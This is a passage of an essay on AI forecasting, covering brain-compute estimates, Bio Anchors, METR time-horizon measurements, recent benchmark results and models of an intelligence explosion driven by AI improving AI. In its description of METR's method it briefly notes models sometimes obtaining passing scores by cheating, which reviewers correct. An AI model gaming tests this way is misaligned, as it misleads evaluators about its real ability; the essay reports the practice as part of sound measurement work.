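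Computer memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times the RTX 5090's 32,000 megabytes of fast memory. Slower storage is cheap, but as Carlsmith notes, a processor sits idle if the data it needs cannot reach it quickly enough. The memory gap affects Moravec's 1999 test, under which robots should have every human and animal skill once their computers match the brain. Robots still lack many of these skills, but a robot with this card would meet only his condition for speed, not the one for memory.

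Grace thought the hardware had become affordable even earlier. A $1,000 computer that works a 40-hour week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than a human worker. She reasoned that a company should be willing to pay about $1 million for a machine that replaces someone at $50 an hour, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade. If Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should therefore have been under way by 2015. It wasn't, so at least one of those assumptions was false.

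### Running a mind and finding one

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. Moravec expected programs to improve along with hardware, and his 1998 paper supported this with evidence from robotics. He observed that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles do, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He also attributed AI's slow progress before 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers had become a hundred thousand times more powerful since 1960, but AI researchers had moved to ever cheaper machines as their funding shrank, so their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS.

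The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples of vision, speech and chess came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on fast processors. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers might not help with those. Hanson also asked whether Moravec's reasoning meant that the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have enough computer power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", but he conceded that finding the program also takes time and labour.

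John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's academic adviser, had raised a sharper version of this objection two decades earlier. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) had argued that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and that engineers could close the gap in a decade. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. He also pointed out that a slow computer can do the same work as a fast one, given more time. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds (just under two days). Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able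 to demonstrate the solution.

McCarthy's argument works if someone already has the program, but much less well if people have to find it by experiment. At two days per picture, a system would need about 5,000 years to learn from a million pictures.

Developers now find most AI programs in roughly this way. They train a neural network by adjusting it over a huge number of examples, which takes far more computation than using the finished system. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network needs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, and training it took about a billion times as many.

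Moravec anticipated part of this. He imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would learn from examples and copy the results into every robot. Such a machine would do 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about a tenth of that yearly total. Moravec's idea of a training computer was sensible, but his price forecast covered only the $1,000 computer inside the robot, leaving out the cost of training and the years people would need to discover a training method that works.

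### Adding the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred her 2020 forecast on training. Her draft report, widely known as "Biological Anchors", estimates when developers will be able to afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) discusses the report.

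Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so Cotra used six guesses based on biology, which the research group Epoch AI has summarised. The lowest was the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. The highest was all the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Three others assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain, but differed in how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The sixth used the human genome.

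Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second puts the lowest guess at about 10²³ operations, the number a brain would do in 32 years. Training GPT-3 took about three times as many, yet GPT-3 could not do most of a skilled adult's work. Either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought, or it learns much more efficiently than GPT-3 did, or both.

Cotra gave each guess a weight and compared the result with the amount of computing that developers could afford each year. That amount depended on the price of computing, developers' budgets and the efficiency of training methods. Her central estimate was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander examined why the original date now seems about twenty years too late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the report's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements.

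Cotra was close on prices and budgets, but far off on how fast training methods would improve. She expected the efficiency of training to rise about 30 percent each year, but it tripled each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not work on that goal directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

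The mistake had a large effect because it compounds. Cotra's assumptions implied that *effective computing*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of its use, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If training needs a trillion times more effective computing than developers have at the start, they would close the gap in about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

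Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method. He thought that estimates of computing based on biology were not a reliable guide to what a future training method would need, and he expected discoveries that no steady trend in efficiency could represent. He also argued that if existing methods could succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then. Alexander replies that progress had been fairly smooth, with no such break by early 2026. He adds that dropping the stranger guesses and keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the forecast date. But he agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

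*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sides with Yudkowsky. It accepts that rough guesses can combine into a useful estimate when each is off by only a factor of two or so, but argues that averaging does not improve guesses that have no connection to the answer. Its example is the guess based on evolution, where nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for over 90 percent of the computing. Their nervous systems have no bearing on how humans evolved, and the post says that including such a figure is a reason to distrust the others. It also argues that the trend has recently broken in the sort of way Yudkowsky had predicted, because models now improve partly by computing for longer before they answer.

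Yudkowsky's criticism of the biological guesses is strong, but the guesses were not the main cause of the error. Crox's calculation moved the date by 13 years by correcting growth rates, which people can measure. Nobody will know whether the guesses were any good until a system reaches human level and its developers know how much computation the training took. For the same reason, the new date of 2030 does not yet show that the method works, even though it agrees with what many forecasters now believe.

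In 1998, Moravec predicted that computers with roughly the processing power of a brain would be cheap within three decades. Few of his colleagues would have made that prediction. Research robots then had about the computing power of an insect, and many experienced AI researchers thought intelligent machines were centuries away. Moravec was right, provided his estimate of the brain's processing power is about right. He was also right that AI would improve greatly with more computing power.

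But the calculation sets neither an earliest nor a latest date. Human-level AI could come earlier, because developers can spend far more than $1,000 on a computer and can find methods that need less computing, or later, because cheap hardware does not guarantee that anyone will find the right method. Moravec himself gave different dates while using the same figure for the brain's computing power. In his 1998 reply to the commentators he spoke of AI "around 2020", and a year later he gave 2040 for a robot with human intellect. He based the later date on his schedule of robot generations, which the retina calculation cannot confirm.

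## Measuring how close AI is to human ability now

Comparing processors with brains shows at most what the hardware could support. To find out what AI systems can do, researchers give them work that people also do and compare the results. The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can accomplish on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

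### How METR measures a time horizon

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean would. The task set METR adopted in January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

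The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a passing score by cheating, and correct the score. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

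OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its success rate was 80 percent on tasks of 25 minutes, according to a METR figure quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts (tdo, 2025). Those two points give a b of about 0.8, and the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

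The human times also come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows a project can often do the same work faster, so a two-hour time horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of a little under an hour. In November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, less than the full working week some press reports described. The paper estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

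If this trend continues, the length will keep doubling every 3.6 months. A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings, so models would reach it in a little over nine months, around September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings, so models would reach it in 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

These dates depend heavily on the doubling time. METR found a doubling time of seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, the time horizon would reach a working year in about 43 months, in the middle of 2030. But there are reasons to prefer the faster trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible speed-up to four months during 2024, and the rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months is also roughly four months per doubling. Epoch AI's *Have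 AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three other measures of AI progress, but notes that they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

An error in the time horizon itself matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times have a consistent error as large as the difference between one person and another. That is about 1.2 doublings, or four months at the current pace, so the date would change little, as with errors in Moravec's estimate of the brain.

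ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. This would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and AI progress look slower than it is.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raise a different objection to METR's curve, which assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier to achieve for this reason. The objection applies less to the rise since March 2025, which started at about an hour, above the range where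 difficulty barely changes.

Single measurements deserve less trust than the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose biology-based forecast had proved too late, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, and well below the nearly 70 hours that would have resulted if February's 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months. The 12-hour and 27-hour results can both be right, because METR changed its tasks in between and the 95 percent confidence interval for the first ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

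### Why ability is getting harder to measure

That interval was so wide because the best models could already do most of the tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It needed longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Fifty tasks of 2,000 hours would take 200,000 hours and cost more than $60 million at the same rate. The results would also take at least a year to arrive, and by then the models would be out of date.

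*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR therefore relied mostly on estimates of human time for its new set of tasks. If this continues, models may pass the 2,000-hour mark before anyone has timed a person on a task that long.

Work that needs judgment is harder still to measure, because no program can check it. METR has added a few such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. They rated the best recent work, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR said that such tasks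 are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There are still too few of them to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

### Reliability and ordinary work

A 50 percent success rate is too low for most jobs. If the best current model's success rate falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, the tasks it can complete 80 percent of the time would be about five hours long, measured by how long they take people, compared with 27 hours at 50 percent. Reaching tasks that take a working year would then take about 31 months at 80 percent instead of 22 at 50 percent. METR has found very similar trends at both success rates, so a stricter standard delays the date but does not stop progress.

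METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99 percent success, because they would require many more short tasks and would depend too much on the choice of method. For example, if the GPT-5 curve holds at such high success rates, a rough calculation suggests that a model with a 27-hour time horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about six minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another curve, in which the AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With that curve, the same model would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of about 23 minutes.

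METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success and rarely involve other people. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The 27-hour figure also doesn't cover physical work, and robots are far behind software.

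Results from real workplaces are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the author and investor Ramez Naam, makes the most forceful case against extending METR's trend to ordinary work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, he puts the time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as high. He also found that the gap was growing.

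Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates that other people had derived from Epoch AI's index, rather than with METR's direct measurements, and this adds a source of error. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, so some of the gap comes from comparing different work. But those differences matter to anyone who wants to know whether AI can do a person's job. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. So 27 hours is a fair measure of what models can do with well-defined software tasks, but a large overestimate of the work an employer could hand over to them.

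### A famous proof and fifty calculations

On 20 November 2026, the day METR published its update, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

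This is very strong evidence that AI can go beyond the best human work in at least one field. Many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed, and the computer check rules out lenient grading. It is weaker evidence about independent research, since a mathematician helped steer the work. Human expertise is not always necessary, though. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists other important open problems that AI has solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which carries a million-dollar prize. In some cases the people instructing the AI had no formal training in mathematics.

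A single famous proof doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Chandra and colleagues tested AI's success rate in theoretical physics with 50 calculations whose answers nobody had published. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less for each, and physicists in neighbouring specialties much longer. One problem required finding a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

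GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each, when it could search the web and run programs but had no hints. Without web access it got 92 percent right, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The models clearly have more breadth, since no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

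The set left out important open problems, and Chandra and colleagues call the rest "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a new case. Physicists do such calculations only after they have built a theory, chosen a question to ask of it and put that question in a form they can calculate. When Chandra and colleagues wrote, AI had made no notable breakthrough in physics on its own. They think it might soon become an excellent independent researcher, but that this will take more than skill at solving problems.

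### Questions that people find easy

Four days after the Riemann proof, researchers at Google published a test of questions that most people can answer (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They gave 18 models 544 questions, in groups of one question and three close variants. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

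*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the question variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because anyone who is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, the five best models found a correct answer in every group when given several tries. They had the ability but could not use it every time, which is a serious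 fault in a system that works without supervision.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from another visual test. Three leading models looked at a photograph of a library shelf with visible gaps and said, on all three attempts, that two more books would not fit. They also said that the taut chains of a horse-drawn plough hung slack. Elorian picked these examples because the models failed on them, so they don't show how common such errors are.

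The pattern would not have surprised Moravec, given how much of the brain's work he attributed to perception. It also matters for the killer-robot scenario, because a machine that acts in the physical world has to judge what it sees, usually on the first try.

### Which kinds of superiority AI has reached

The forecasts of the 1990s used several standards for machine intelligence, and the results of 2026 meet some of them but not others.

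| Standard | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A computer matches some human thinking abilities (Warwick, by 2045) | Met |
| Reasoning programs are "quite superhuman" (Moravec, about 2031) | Met in parts of mathematics and in well-defined physics calculations |
| Human-level AI | Not met; judgment, vision and consistency fall short |
| Superintelligence | Not met |
| There is no job that people do better than robots (Moravec, about 2040) | Not met |

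Human-level AI could still arrive before 2040. If Naam's 16 minutes is the right starting point and the time horizon for real work doubles only every seven months, it would reach a working year in the middle of 2034, after about 12.9 doublings over seven and a half years. The date would slip past 2040 only if the doubling time were more than a year. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest, but four months is too short to establish a trend.

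Models with a time horizon of a working year would still fall short of human-level AI if they could not interpret images reliably or tell a promising research question from a poor one. Developers have made the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because they can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. They have no equally easy way to reward good judgment. Moravec's date for human intellect therefore depends largely on whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. METR's test-design task gives a small early sign that it might, since the best model went from clearly below the bar to borderline in about a year.

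## Testing the step from human level to far beyond it

Human-level AI would make only the first of the four claims true. The usual argument that superintelligence would soon follow comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI.

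Good started from a machine already far beyond human ability, and Moravec applied the same reasoning to one that merely equals human engineers. This extension is reasonable because a company with a program that can do an engineer's work can run as many copies as its computers can handle. But both versions need a premise that Good passed over: AI's ability to improve AI must grow at least as fast as the difficulty of improving it. If each improvement makes the next one twice as hard to find, but makes the machine only 50 percent better at finding it, each round takes a third longer than the last and there is no intelligence explosion.

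### A simple model of the feedback

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do in a day on a fixed set of computers. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The simplest model has two rules:

S = E^r

new effort per day = S

The first rule describes how hard it is to improve software. Each time total effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. The second rule is that AI supplies the effort and better AI supplies more of it, which creates a feedback loop.

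Doubling S requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. An endless series of these doublings would take 3.4 years in total. Real doublings can't continue forever, so in practice software would run into some other limit within that time, such as the most that anyone can get out of the available chips.

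If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The second takes 16 months and the third nearly 22. Progress continues but keeps slowing unless people add more computers or researchers.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
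| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as productive. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human level from superintelligence, so the model can't be used to predict a date, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on whether r is above or below 1.

### Estimates of r, and Thorstad's objections

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a type of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which is too low for an explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top, so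 the evidence is consistent with both a steady slowdown and an explosion.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks those who expect an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. One of his examples is computer chips. Economists have found that doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

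This example is weaker than it looks. Over about four decades, research effort on chips doubled a little more than four times, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an r of roughly 5. Yearly effort can stand in for total effort here because the two grow at about the same rate when growth is steady. So ideas can become much harder to find while r stays far above 1. This r is weak evidence about AI software, though, and better chips also need new factories, which take years to build.

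Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains on measures such as the ratings of chess programs, so a thousandfold improvement in software may add less ability than one would expect. He also argues that a process can't go faster than its slowest necessary step. In AI research that step may be the experiments, which need scarce chips.

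A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives an idea of how much this matters. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46. In the feedback model, this raises the threshold for an explosion from an r of 1 to about 1.8. With Davidson and Houlden's central value for r, 1.2, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last. The real obstacle may be smaller, because better software makes some experiments need less computing power and better researchers waste fewer experiments.

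Attempts to measure whether labour can replace computing power in AI research have not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies. One version of their analysis implied that labour can replace computing power, but another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, implied that it cannot.

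### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By late 2026 AI companies had some evidence from their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether AI has begun to speed up its own development at one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

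The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

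When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

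METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably helped in late 2025. People remain essential to the work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

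Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The 1.9 figure comes from test scores that METR could discuss, but readers have to take the 80 percent largely on trust.

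There are some reasons to give METR that trust. It disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. But METR depends on companies for future access, and Anthropic chose to invite it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, when evidence of fast progress might be welcome.

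### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the result is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works out how much research labour would explain doubled progress.

Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and computing power has not sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's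 final estimate, which is very uncertain, is that labour has to rise about tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic worked ten days for each day that passed outside.

The estimate is close to the figure of about twelve reported by Anthropic's own staff. But that figure comes from informal polls in which employees answered with emoji, and the other evidence suggests a lower one. Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the extra code implies researchers' output has more than doubled if the code's quality has not fallen, though some of his colleagues disagree.

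The economist Karthik Tadepalli suggests a better question, which is what researchers would give up to keep their AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its computing power for experiments to losing its best models. OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. Their answers implied that a typical researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power to use the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. By Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 10 to 12 percent faster.

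These answers come from a different company, and they compare new models with an older AI system, so they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Still, a gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large for anyone to rely much on self-reports.

Tadepalli also doubts that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. If Anthropic increased those chips in proportion to its researchers' output, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. This matters for the feedback model because chips cost money and take time to make, so an acceleration that needs ever more of them will be slower than one that needs only better software.

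The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. The blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers together.

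The next year or two should help decide between these explanations. A new training method that arrived late would raise Anthropic's pace once and then leave it roughly steady, while a strong feedback loop would keep raising it. So far the data show one increase, and part of it depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

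Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimate of r, separates the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second, where a shortage of computing power could still limit progress to several times its present pace, and a little about the third. He considers an explosion more likely than before but thinks "it could still go either way". That seems right, because the result shows that AI helps its developers substantially but not what will happen once they have used up the first gains.

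### A forecast that moved by years

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published its expected dates for several milestones often enough for anyone to follow how they change. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human programmers. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of AI research, including choosing what to study. The next milestone is AI that at least equals the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, followed by superintelligence.

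| Published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate | Eli Lifland's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row gives an earlier date for a harder milestone. In August, Lifland expected automated programming in 2030, but three months later he expected AI to take over all of AI research in 2027.

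The forecast dates moved for different reasons each time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group said that improvements to the model, especially in how it treated AI's contribution to research, had changed its views more than new evidence had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again in April, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, a new AI model, had impressed him.

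By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above their unaided speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed. That is about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

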